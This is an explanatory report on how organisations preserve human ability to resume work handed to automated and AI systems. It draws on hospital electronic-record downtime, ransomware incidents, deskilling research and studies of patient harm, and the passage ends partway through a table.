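# Keeping humans able to take back work delegated to AI systems

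## What must be in place before people can resume work a machine has been doing?

Organisations now use computers, and increasingly artificial intelligence (AI), for much work that their staff once did by hand. Delegated work is any work an organisation has handed to a machine, even if a person still reviews the result. If the machine fails or someone has to switch it off, people may have to resume the work, often at short notice. This is called a takeover, and recoverability is the ability to complete one in time and to an acceptable standard.

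Suppose that at two in the morning a hospital ward loses its electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores patient notes, orders, drug charts and results. Patients still need their drugs at the usual hours. The nurse in charge has to find out which patient should get which drug next, at what dose, and whether the last dose was given.

Health PEI's *Using the 724 Downtime Application* (2025) sets out what hospitals in the Canadian province of Prince Edward Island do when their electronic records are unavailable. A nurse goes to a specially labelled computer that holds a recent copy of the records and signs in with an emergency user name. Anyone who has forgotten the password must ring the service centre. The nurse checks how recently the copy was updated, then prints each patient's drug chart for yesterday, today and tomorrow. The screen marks overdue doses, but the printed chart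 does not. Staff then write new drug orders in blank boxes at the end of the chart and send copies to the pharmacy by pneumatic tube or on foot. The laboratory phones through urgent results. The ward should have enough paper forms for 24 hours.

Downtime is any period when a system people rely on is unavailable. The term covers planned maintenance as well as failure, as in the procedures of Stony Brook Medicine in New York. The fallback is the set of tools, records and procedures people use during downtime, such as the labelled computer, the printed charts, the forms and the rules for using them.

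### Five things a takeover needs

Before people can resume work a machine has been doing, they need information about the current state of the work, the skill to do it, a procedure they know, and enough time. There must also be enough people who meet these conditions.

Copied information starts to go out of date at once. University of Toledo's *Computer downtime* (2026), a nursing guideline from Ohio, provides for three kinds of copy. Staff use a read-only version of the record when the main system fails, a web version when they also lose the link to the data centre, and a standalone computer with its own backup power when the whole network is down. Whichever they use, they have to add anything that happened between the last report and the printout. Some entries on a printed chart are calculated rather than observed. Western Health's *Downtime* (2023), a guide from an Australian hospital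 group, warns that the software uses the last recorded rate to calculate when an infusion bag will run out, so an extra dose given since then makes the printed time wrong.

Clinicians who lose access to an electronic health record need a good chart and the skill to act on it, because they also lose the system's ready-made sets of orders, cross-checks and standard doses. ASPR TRACIE's *Information Technology Failures/Cyber Incidents*, guidance from the US health department, notes that a growing number of hospital clinicians have never used paper records. Some may never have calculated a drip rate by hand, as they would have to if an attack disabled the programmed pumps. Skill does not make up for poor information, however. After ransomware (malicious software that locks computers until the victim pays) hit the US hospital group Ascension in May 2024, a nurse with two decades in neonatal intensive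 care told reporters it was "hard to decipher which was the correct dose" on the medication record (WUWF, 2024).

People also have to know the procedure before they need it, including the password and what to do when they are in doubt. Under Western Health's *EMR Planned Downtime Action Card* (2023), a nurse who is unsure of a drug order asks a doctor to review it. If doubt remains, the nurse crosses out the printed entry and switches to a paper order. Without such a rule, each nurse would have to invent one. But following the rule takes a doctor's time, and at night there may be only one doctor to ask.

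Taking work back requires enough people as well as the right skills. ASPR TRACIE advises hospitals to expect every department to need more staff during a major downtime: runners to carry orders, scribes, additional nurses, and people to label and file the paper. Many of these jobs require no medical knowledge, but in a long outage more of the regular staff are likely to be absent, and contract staff are hard to attract. The extra work continues after the system returns, when staff have to enter and check what they did on paper, a task known as reconciliation. To limit this work, Toledo has nurses type in every dose only if the outage lasted less than eight hours. After a longer outage, they scan the paper charts instead.

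How much time is enough depends on the work. When Toledo's staff learn that an unplanned outage will last less than an hour, they pass on only the urgent orders and leave the rest until the system is back. Other work cannot wait that long. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that operators of an industrial plant can shut down a process by hand if they can leave it alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A process that fails within seconds needs a reliable automatic response instead. Bainbridge concluded that nobody should build the plant if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

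Some requirements take far longer than minutes to meet. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe an organisation that uses AI to maintain an important software service and relies on an automated checker to find faults in each change. When the checker becomes unavailable, company policy is for experienced staff to review the changes instead, but the policy does not establish that they still can. If they cannot, training them takes time to have an effect and does not help with the decisions they make in the meantime. Gan and Gan therefore do not count a promise to retrain staff as a reserve.

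### Bainbridge's argument

Automation itself tends to erode two of the requirements, skill and information. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how. In her account, a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and step in when it goes wrong. These are the hard parts of the old job, and the operator stayed able to do them by doing the routine parts that the machine has taken over.

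Physical skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent years watching a machine control a process may have become a beginner at controlling it by hand. Someone in practice can bring a process to a new level smoothly and in a few actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. A beginner also has to wait to see the effect of each action, and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from the last correction. People usually take over because something has gone wrong, and an abnormal process demands more skill than a normal one.

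Knowledge also fades, and people recall it faster when they use it often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that these operators' successors would lack that experience.

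An operator taking over also needs a picture of what the process is doing now. This picture consists more of predictions and decisions already made than of raw readings, and it takes time to form. Operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. Someone who has not been controlling the process lacks this picture and must act on very little information if a failure develops quickly.

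Bainbridge argues that neither monitoring nor written procedures solves the problem. Operators who only monitor can call a supervisor if something looks wrong, but the supervisor's skills fade too. Even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so automatic alarms are needed, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when it weighs more factors, and does so faster, than any human can. Written procedures cannot cover every event, so managers who train operators to follow instructions still depend on the operators' intelligence when something happens that the instructions don't cover. This leads to Bainbridge's last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in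 training the humans.

Bainbridge allowed two exceptions to the argument. Nobody has to take over a process that is simple and cheap to shut down, and where alarms are frequent, operators get practice by dealing with them. A hospital ward in a rare, long outage fits neither exception. It resembles Bainbridge's example of an aircraft in the air, which the crew have to stabilise because they cannot stop it. The paper does not give the rate at which skills fade or the amount of practice that would preserve them, and an organisation planning for a takeover needs both. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

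In Gan and Gan's model, managers foresee the loss of skill and may accept it anyway, because a better automated checker makes each extra unit of human skill less valuable while the checker works. If the model is right, having little human skill in reserve doesn't prove that managers were careless, and warning them about deskilling may not be enough to change what they do.

### Lost skill, missing skill and misplaced trust

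Bainbridge called a job "deskilled" when automation had reduced it to monitoring. Writers on medical AI now apply the word to the person. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation to make a case about doctors similar to Bainbridge's, and its glossary separates two conditions. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through long reliance on the technology. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire the skill because the machine did the work during training. Pilots called colleagues in something like the second condition "children of the magenta line", after the coloured course line on the cockpit display that they followed without the skill or confidence to fly by hand.

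The vocabulary is not settled. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine*, a review of the literature, uses "upskilling inhibition" for the loss of chances to learn, and *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) adds "mis-skilling" for wrong habits people pick up from a machine's errors. The most important distinction for taking back work is between deskilling and never-skilling. A deskilled nurse may need a refresher, while a nurse who never learned the skill needs the original training and a colleague who still knows enough to give it. As experienced staff retire, a department can go from deskilling to never-skilling with no change in its headcount.

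Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, is a fault of attention and trust, and people whose skills are intact can still have it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. A nurse who overlooks a wrong dose because the software raised no alert makes an omission error, while one who gives a wrong dose because the software recommended it makes a commission error. In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. It hinders recovery mainly before the takeover starts, because people who defer to a machine are slow to see that they need to take over from it.

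### Four ways to lose a machine

An outage is the simplest case because nobody is trying to prevent the repair. Hardware fails, a fire cuts the power, or an update goes wrong and brings down systems that did not depend on the updated software. If the downtime was planned, staff also know when it will end and can print their charts beforehand.

An attack may disable the fallback along with the system. Ascension lost some of its phones as well as its records. Technicians may also have to take healthy systems offline to stop the damage from spreading. Afterwards, the hospital has to satisfy outside partners that its network is safe before they reconnect, which can take days to weeks, according to ASPR TRACIE. For this reason, many hospitals keep some laptops permanently off the network. Attackers may also get in through another organization. In November, Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Suspected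 ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital* that French investigators were examining whether hackers had reached the University Hospital of Guadeloupe through an IT supplier. Ward staff may not know at first whether an attack caused an outage. Topping (2026) described one such case the same month, in *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident*, where an attack was only suspected.

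A supplier or an authority can also withdraw a system. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, lists vendor withdrawal, regulatory action, political trouble, public backlash and second thoughts about cost among the reasons organisations stop using AI systems. Unlike an attack, withdrawal may come with notice. But it may also be permanent, and a fallback designed to last a day or a week is then of little help. Frimpong argues that human ability does not return by itself once the system has gone, because the skilled staff and their unwritten knowledge may have gone too, yet organisations often assume that it will return.

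In the remaining case, the machine still runs but people no longer trust it. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon built an experimental tool that scored job applicants from one to five stars. It had learned from past hiring to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", and Amazon dropped the project after deciding that it could not reliably correct the bias. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims for suspected fraud, with dual nationality as one of the risk factors. According to Frimpong, a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. When trust fails, the people taking over have plenty of records but cannot rely on them, because the machine's past outputs were recorded as if they were facts. They also have to notice the problem themselves, which is hard when the system keeps running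 but its output is wrong.

Lawmakers have dealt more fully with stopping the machine than with what happens afterwards. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can override the output, stay aware of automation bias, and stop the system in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*). That article does not cover who does the work after that. Another article requires organisations to assign oversight to competent people but, as Gan and Gan point out, does not specify how those people should stay competent when AI does the routine work. The duties for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to a law firm's summary (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

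### Why hospitals are the test case

Doctors use a hospital's electronic health record (EHR) system to order drugs, scans and blood tests, and laboratories use it to return results. It also exchanges data with the pharmacy, radiology, billing and alert systems. When it goes down, the hospital loses access to its records, much of its internal communication and many of its automatic safety checks at once, and the connected systems may stop for lack of input. Patients still need care, so the staff have to take over whether or not they are ready.

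Hospitals also do this often, and in public. In October 2026, a month before the outages in Guadeloupe and New Hampshire, a hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, switched to paper while it replaced its computers and network, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). Between such events, the same staff take over for shorter, easier periods during planned maintenance. Hospitals publish their downtime procedures, reporters interview the nurses, and researchers have good reason to study the results, because errors and delays during downtime can harm patients. Taking over from an EHR is easier than taking over from AI in one respect, because an EHR mostly stores and passes on information, and the doctors and nurses who lose it were already making the clinical decisions themselves.

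## What happens to patients when a hospital loses its computers?

A ransomware attack on a hospital makes the patients already there more likely to die during their stay. The best evidence is *Hacked to Pieces?* by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), which covers attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Studies of patients turned away from attacked hospitals have had less consistent results.

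### Deaths in attacked hospitals

The researchers first built a list of attacks, using a method described in an earlier working paper with the same title by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay. They combined data from HackNotice, a company that tracks cyber threats, with the breach reports that US law requires healthcare organisations to file. They also searched news coverage for diverted ambulances, cancelled operations and system failures. The list contains 374 attacks on healthcare providers, 74 of which hit a total of 163 hospitals. The researchers then linked the list to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The claims show how many patients each hospital treated every week and whether each inpatient left alive. The data exclude most patients under 65, as well as older people with a private Medicare plan.

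The attacked hospitals differed from other hospitals, so comparing them with all the others could mislead. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* (McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues, 2023) found that they had higher revenue and were nearly twice as likely to be major trauma centres, although their electronic records were no more or less advanced. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay therefore used two narrower comparisons. The main one matched attacked hospitals with others in the same state but in a different hospital market, because nearby hospitals would be taking in the displaced patients. The alternative used hospitals attacked at least five weeks later, which presumably share whatever attracts attackers. This second comparison works only if the timing of an attack is close to random. Consistent with that, patient numbers, revenue and death rates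 in the previous week did not predict when an attack would come.

Hospitals treated 17 to 24% fewer patients in the first week of a ransomware attack, and patient numbers recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

Measuring deaths is harder. Hospitals under attack often turn ambulances away, so the people they admit that week are not their usual patients. To get round this, the researchers looked at people who were already in a bed when the attack began. They compared them with people who had entered hospital in the previous five weeks and whose stay had ended before the attack. They then made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack:

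extra risk = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

A₁ is the death rate among patients who were in an attacked hospital when the attack began, and A₀ is the rate among those whose stay had already ended. C₁ and C₀ are the same two rates at the comparison hospitals, around the same date. The second subtraction is necessary because, with or without an attack, people in hospital on any given day are sicker than people who have finished their stay. The researchers also adjusted for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other differences between patients.

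In their appendix, Neprash and colleagues estimate that an attack raised patients' risk of death by 1.27 percentage points compared with matched hospitals and by 1.40 points compared with hospitals attacked later. The average death rates in the two comparisons were 3.74% and 3.64%, which gives the relative increases of 34% and 38% in the abstract. An attack therefore led to about 13 or 14 additional deaths for every 1,000 Medicare patients who were in the hospital when it began. The standard errors are fairly large, so the true number could plausibly be as low as 4 or as high as 23.

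The absolute figure is safer to use than the percentages, which are relative to the average risk for all patients in the comparison, including those whose stay had ended. The patients exposed to the attack were sicker than average. Before adjustment, patients still in hospital had a death rate two to three percentage points higher than the others. The rise was probably closer to a fifth or a quarter of their own normal risk.

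*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, puts the published study's total at 69 to 76 Medicare deaths over the six years, or about one a month. Combined with the extra risk, this total implies that about 5,400 Medicare patients were in an attacked hospital when an attack began. The total for patients of all ages must be higher if attacks also harm people outside the Medicare data, but these figures don't show how much higher.

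Leaving out two very large attacks, on Universal Health Services and the Hackensack health system, lowers the estimates only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, but makes them less certain. A more serious limitation is that the study counts only deaths before discharge. If an attack delays discharges, some patients who would have died soon after leaving may die in hospital instead, which would raise the count even if nobody died sooner.

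### Patients who go elsewhere

Some patients never reach the attacked hospital. On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit a group of four hospitals in San Diego County that handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. The group had no electronic records for a month, and ambulances took patients to other hospitals. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied 19,857 visits to two nearby emergency departments that belonged to a different organisation and whose computers were working normally.

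| At the two neighbouring emergency departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 6,114 | 7,039 | 6,704 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left before seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Median time in the department for patients the hospital admitted | 614 min | 822 min | 680 min |
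| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Median time from arrival to brain scan, suspected strokes | 19 min | 18 min | 20 min |

Visits rose by 15%, but the share of patients who gave up and left nearly doubled, from 2.6% to 5.1%, and the typical patient who needed a bed spent almost three and a half hours longer in the emergency department. The number of stroke patients more than doubled, yet they waited no longer for a scan, which suggests that staff still treated the most urgent cases promptly while others waited. Dameff and colleagues also found no significant change in how many patients came back within a week.

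The San Diego study covered one attack in one county and had no comparison hospitals elsewhere, so a seasonal rise in illness or injuries could account for part of the change. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) covered disruptive attacks on California hospitals from 2014 to 2020. Emergency visits and admissions at the attacked hospitals were both about 8% below normal in the first week after an attack and about 16% below in the second, according to HealthDay's *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware*. Both took up to eight weeks to return to normal. Emergency visits at nearby hospitals rose for up to four weeks and were 7% above normal in the third, but admissions there did not change significantly. The rise in emergency visits matches the direction of the change in San Diego, but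 the typical increase was about half as large.

The strongest sign that longer waits might worsen outcomes comes from patients whose hearts had stopped. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) examined cardiac arrests at the same neighbouring organisation over the same twelve weeks. Among people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% before the attack to 4.5% during it, and returned to about 40% afterwards.

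These percentages come from very few people. Before the attack, four of 10 patients recovered well, compared with one of 22 during it and five of 12 afterwards. In the weeks before and after combined, nine of 22 patients recovered well. That is a large gap from the attack period to put down to chance, but it is a difference of only eight patients. Three other patients from the attack period survived with serious brain damage.

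Pham and colleagues suggest that diverted ambulances took longer to reach a hospital, or that staff had too many patients to manage. They did not have complete data on journey times, or on whether a bystander had started resuscitation. Longer ambulance journeys would not easily explain why patients who had an arrest inside the neighbouring hospitals also did badly, since they would have avoided most of that delay. Only 1 of these 16 patients recovered well during the attack, compared with 8 of 18 before and after. The patients during the attack may also have had a poorer outlook from the start. Of all arrests in that period, 8 of 38 began with a heart rhythm that an electric shock can correct, which makes an arrest easier to survive, compared with 16 of 40 in the other two periods.

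The appendix to *Hacked to Pieces?*, which covers many attacks, is more reassuring. Neprash and colleagues applied their comparison to hospitals in the same region as an attacked one and found that the death rate rose by 0.13 percentage points from a base of 4.0%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate for the nearest neighbours alone was 0.03 points, but it is so uncertain that the true rise could be almost a full point. McGlave and colleagues had also found no increase at neighbouring hospitals in the working paper.

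Both results could be right because they concern different people. The regional analysis includes only patients who were already in the neighbouring hospital when the attack began, not those brought there later by ambulance. It also averages over all the attacks, some of which caused little disruption, while San Diego's lasted a month. A few dozen cardiac arrests would hardly affect a whole hospital's death rate. The evidence therefore gives no reason to expect a general rise in deaths among patients already in a neighbouring hospital, but it does not rule out serious harm to the diverted patients who needed the most urgent care.

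### The WannaCry attack in England

England's experience in 2017 seems at first to contradict the American findings. On Friday 12 May, ransomware called WannaCry infected 34 hospital trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and some other services in the National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared the infected trusts with uninfected ones. Admissions at infected trusts fell by 6% in the following week, and planned admissions fell more than emergency ones. The infected trusts cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. The study found no difference in deaths.

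However, WannaCry was a much milder test. A security researcher stopped it spreading the same evening by activating a switch hidden in the software, and the fall in admissions was about a third of the smallest fall in the US study. Five infected trusts had to divert ambulances, but most hospitals nearby were still working.

The study also had little chance of detecting the kind of harm that Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay found. Ghafur and colleagues counted deaths in emergency departments but not on the wards, where the American patients died. Emergency department deaths are rare, about 0.3 per trust per day. They estimated no change at infected trusts, but with a margin of error of 0.1 deaths a day in either direction, they could have missed a rise of a third. They call mortality a crude measure of harm and note that they could not assess complications or changes in care.

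*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, by contrast, studied English hospitals over several years and found that those affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about seven points higher in 2017. This is weak evidence that the attack killed anyone, because the index covers far more than a week of disruption and hospitals with outdated computers may have had other problems that raised their death rates. WannaCry therefore neither confirms nor refutes the American estimate. It does show that hospitals can get through a short attack without a detectable rise in emergency-department deaths.

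### Which patients are most exposed

Death rates for whole hospitals don't show the large differences between patients. Straw and colleagues collected 59 studies of cyberattacks from 13 countries and searched health forums on Reddit for accounts by patients and staff. They identified 316 harms, 132 in the studies and 184 in the posts.

People with a stroke, a cardiac arrest, sepsis or major injuries may die or suffer permanent damage if a scan, blood test or transfusion is late. In one post, a staff member described a four-hour delay for troponin, a blood test that doctors use to diagnose heart attacks. Distance can add to the delay. The review cites research that found patients at attacked rural hospitals were four to seven times further from the nearest working alternative, in distance and travel time, than patients at urban ones.

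Other patients depend on digital systems for treatment they are already receiving and can deteriorate quickly without it. An attack may cut off a person with diabetes from their glucose sensor readings at home. If they become dangerously ill, they may then arrive at a hospital where the same attack has disrupted blood testing. People partway through radiotherapy need a record of the doses they have already had and a working machine. Some cancer doctors who lost a chemotherapy system had to reconstruct doses from memory. Intensive care patients are also vulnerable because computers often calculate their doses and track trends that staff would otherwise have to follow themselves. In the US data, the rise in deaths was larger among patients in intensive care and those with several illnesses.

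The review also reports less dramatic harms that would not necessarily show up in a hospital's death rate. At one centre, the share of hip-fracture patients who developed pressure ulcers in hospital rose from 2.1% before an attack to 3.1% afterwards. Elsewhere, staff who missed an allergy when admitting a patient were unlikely to discover it on the ward. Dying patients waited for pain relief, and one nurse or doctor reported taking six hours to get morphine orders and move a patient to comfort care. Cancelled screening may cause harm that nobody sees for months.

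The 316 harms include both injuries and disruptions that the reviewers judged to be a risk to safety, so the total is not a count of injured patients. The reviewers could not verify the Reddit posts against medical records, and 40 of the 59 studies were qualitative. The total therefore cannot show how often harm occurs, or whether cancer patients face a greater risk than stroke patients. The review does show how different kinds of patients come to harm, and in how many places the same problems recur.

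Some cases are also likely to be missing, because staff usually report accidents through the hospital's computers, which the attack may have disabled, and some staff wrote on Reddit that they feared losing their jobs if they raised problems. However, one study in the review found no difference in mortality or length of stay at a US trauma service between years with and without an attack. The study compared whole years, so it could easily have missed an effect that lasted only a few weeks.

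### An outage without an attacker

A hospital hit by ransomware loses its computers and also has to contain the attack. An outage caused by an ordinary software fault could, in principle, help show how much harm comes from losing the computers alone.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that caused computer failures around the world. Researchers measured its effect on US hospitals by regularly checking whether the hospitals' internet-connected systems responded. Their study in *JAMA Network Open* found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025). Of the 1,098 affected services identified, 239 directly concerned patients, such as systems for viewing scans or medical records, and 169 supported hospital operations, such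 as staff scheduling. Many services returned within six hours, but 43 were down for more than 48 hours.

CrowdStrike called the analysis "junk science" because the researchers had not asked the hospitals whether they used its software or whether the systems that didn't respond were really down. The objection is partly fair, since a system may fail to respond for other reasons, as the researchers acknowledged. Their method can also miss services behind a firewall or in the cloud, so they could have overcounted or undercounted the disruptions. The scans do show that a single supplier's mistake may affect hundreds of hospitals on the same morning, when neighbouring hospitals may be less able to help. But even if every disruption was real, the scans contain no information about treatment, delays or deaths, so they cannot show whether losing computers to a fault is safer for patients than losing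 them to an attack.

### Why the cause of the deaths remains unclear

If a patient dies after receiving the wrong dose of a drug during a cyberattack, the Medicare claim would look the same whatever caused the error. The printed chart may have been out of date. The nurse may never have learned to calculate the dose by hand, or may have had too many patients to check it. Or the dose may have been right that morning but wrong by the afternoon, while the blood test that would have shown this was still waiting in the laboratory.

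The neighbouring hospitals can partly separate these causes. Their records were available and their staff did not have to work on paper, so any harm there must have come from crowding, delay or the journey. Neprash and colleagues did not detect an increase in deaths among the neighbours' existing patients, although one might expect at least some increase if crowding were enough to explain the deaths in attacked hospitals. The attacked hospitals also had fewer patients than usual. This suggests that the main problem was how the attacked hospitals had to work, and not simply the number of patients.

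Several explanations remain. Paper records take more staff time, so a hospital can be short of nurses even with a fifth fewer patients, and test results can still be late. Lost information and lost skill can also make each other worse, since an experienced nurse may notice a gap in the chart that a new one would miss. Straw and colleagues report that junior doctors who had trained entirely on digital systems struggled with paper, and that younger nurses found attacks more distressing than older colleagues did. These accounts make lack of skill a plausible cause, but they do not connect it to any patient's outcome.

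The extra 13 or 14 deaths per 1,000 patients therefore don't measure deskilling, and researchers can't use them to calculate how many lives more practice on paper would save. To do that, they would need to know who was on duty, what experience those staff had of working on paper, what information they could see, and when each test and drug arrived. A hospital's computers normally record much of this automatically, but during an attack the hospital has to collect it by hand, when staff already have more paperwork than they can manage.

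## Why do hospital downtime plans break down within days?

Hospitals write most downtime plans for an outage that lasts a few hours and affects only the record system. During such an outage, staff can consult a recent copy of the records, telephone the laboratory and postpone whatever is not urgent. A serious cyberattack often disables the copy and the telephones as well. The outage also lasts long enough for any copy still available to go out of date, paper to run out and postponed work to become urgent.

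When ransomware hit Sky Lakes Medical Center in Oregon in October 2020, its procedures "worked very well for the first 24-48 hours", but "then they all broke down", its director of information systems, John Gaede, told Wicklund (2023, *How Sky Lakes Medical Center Overcame a Ransomware Attack*). *Hacking Acute Care* (Van Boven, Kusters and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with nine emergency clinicians and IT staff from four hospitals in Europe and the United States that had suffered major attacks. One said that their hospital technically had a downtime plan, but nothing usable for "multiple days to weeks on end".

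These interviews help explain why plans fail, especially alongside the histories of particular attacks, but they can't show how often plans fail. The researchers looked only for attacks that had seriously disrupted emergency care, and 21 of the 25 hospitals they approached did not take part. Opinions also varied. One interviewee with an IT background thought the preparation had been adequate, and some said that earlier short outages had helped.

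### The first hour

Just after noon on 26 October 2020, an employee at Sky Lakes clicked a link in an email about a bonus. The computer blinked, the employee restarted it, and nothing seemed wrong. By 11 p.m. the attackers had begun encrypting files, and at 3:30 a.m. the IT department called Gaede. The team turned to the hospital's communications platform, but the ransomware encrypted everything there within minutes. They then shut down the whole network of more than 2,500 computers and 600 servers.

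Hospital downtime plans often leave out a total shutdown because hospitals typically assume they will still have at least a read-only copy of their records, according to *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019). The paper examines one such shutdown at a 300-bed hospital on the US East Coast, where ransomware in 2016 left staff without any systems for about 48 hours, and gradual restoration took another 48. The hospital had complied with the relevant regulations and had its IT disaster plans on file. US rules require hospitals to have a contingency plan, but they don't explain how to write one or check that it works.

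Communication often fails at the same time as the records. Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the public health service, including 54 acute hospitals. Attackers launched ransomware on its network at 1 a.m. on 14 May 2021, and hospitals were reporting locked systems before 3 a.m. The HSE switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review by PwC that the HSE's board commissioned, reports that this shut the attackers out but also left staff without email and networked telephones. Staff switched to mobile phones, old analogue lines, fax machines and meetings in person.

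Even with a working phone, people need to know whom to call. On 13 October 2021, ransomware locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed general hospital in Israel. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the hospital had kept its contact lists on those computers. Staff also lost their lists of the patients on their wards and those due at the clinics. In van Boven's study, several people first learned of the attack on their hospital from the local news.

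An outage can also leave hospital staff without usable instructions. Emergency departments in van Boven's study had kept their treatment protocols on the hospital computers, so staff had to find replacements on the internet or borrow them from other hospitals. Some departments had paper forms, but often nobody had told the staff where they were. Larsen and Hoffman's interviewees reported that outdated downtime procedures were still lying beside the current ones. Many also said that some colleagues knew only half the steps and made up something "close enough" for the rest. The next shift then had to continue work that the previous one had done in its own way.

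Reports of safety incidents give some idea of how common this is. Davis's *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says* describes an earlier study in which Larsen and other colleagues examined three years of reports from a large health system in the mid-Atlantic United States and found 76 incidents related to downtime, some of it planned. In 35 of these (46%), the hospital had no downtime procedure or staff had not followed it. Only 21 reports (28%) indicated that staff had carried out the procedure successfully.

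Staff file these reports only when something has gone wrong, so the 46% is not the failure rate of downtime procedures. The 28% may be more worrying, since in those cases staff followed the procedure and an incident happened anyway. About half of the incidents involved the laboratory, where the biggest difficulty was labelling and tracking samples, and staff often had to take the patient's blood again.

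### The first two days

At Sky Lakes, staff wrote everything on paper or in spreadsheets, and runners carried it between departments. Few staff had been trained to work this way. The hospital used up its prescription pads, then bought all the paper in stock at the local Walmart and Staples. One fax machine "literally blew up from overuse", Wicklund reports. The hospital also had to shut down its imaging system and could not provide scans for several days.

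A ward that stocks only enough paper forms for a day can follow its downtime plan for only a day. *Management of a critical downtime event involving integrated electronic health record* (Dave, Boorman and Walker, 2020) reports that an Australian teaching hospital ran short of paper during a six-day outage in 2017. The drug orders stored in the hospital's downtime copy were also about to expire at one point.

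Extra paper cannot keep a laboratory running at its normal rate. Larsen and Hoffman's hospital could process about 6,000 tests an hour because only 15% of them needed any human involvement. Without the network, the analysers still worked, but staff had to enter every order and copy out every result by hand. No hospital could employ enough people to do this at the usual speed, and the laboratory might not have room for them. Doctors and nurses elsewhere in the hospital did not realise how much the work had changed and kept ordering the usual range of tests.

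Results took an average of 20 minutes (62%) longer than normal. Troponin, the blood test for heart attacks, took twice as long. These figures probably understate the delay, because they only cover the time until the analyser printed the result. Staff were supposed to write down when they reported it to a doctor but rarely did, and interviewees said that delays had run to several hours. The number of tests was also small, and the paper records from a second hospital were too incomplete to use.

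Hospitals can reduce the load by doing less. Emergency departments in van Boven's study ordered only urgent tests. Hillel Yaffe had senior doctors decide which patients needed a test, a scan or a bed, and stopped all operations that were not life-saving. It also asked ambulance crews to avoid bringing in people with mild or moderate injuries where possible.

Postponing work is a good response to a short outage, because the hospital can catch up afterwards. In a long outage, some of the postponed patients get worse. Hillel Yaffe gradually resumed surgery from the second week after the attack, before it had recovered its patient records. At first, its surgeons considered only cases where waiting had become more dangerous than operating.

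### Systems that nobody had listed

Days after a network goes down, hospitals are still discovering what depended on it. Gaede learned that Sky Lakes had lost its heated pavements just as the snow was starting. Hillel Yaffe had about 100 specialised systems in addition to its main ones. After ransomware hit Johnson Memorial Health in Indiana in October 2021, maternity nurses were praying that the fetal monitors would not go down. The monitors then stopped sending alerts outside the labour rooms, according to KFF Health News' *What One Hospital's Slow Recovery From a Cyberattack Means for Patients*. The table also includes an attack on a French hospital from Straw and colleagues' review.

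| What staff lost | Hospital | What they did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Security bracelets that track newborn babies | Johnson Memorial | Guarded the doors of the unit |
| Fetal-monitor alerts outside the labour rooms | Johnson Memorial | Put a nurse in every room to watch the screen |
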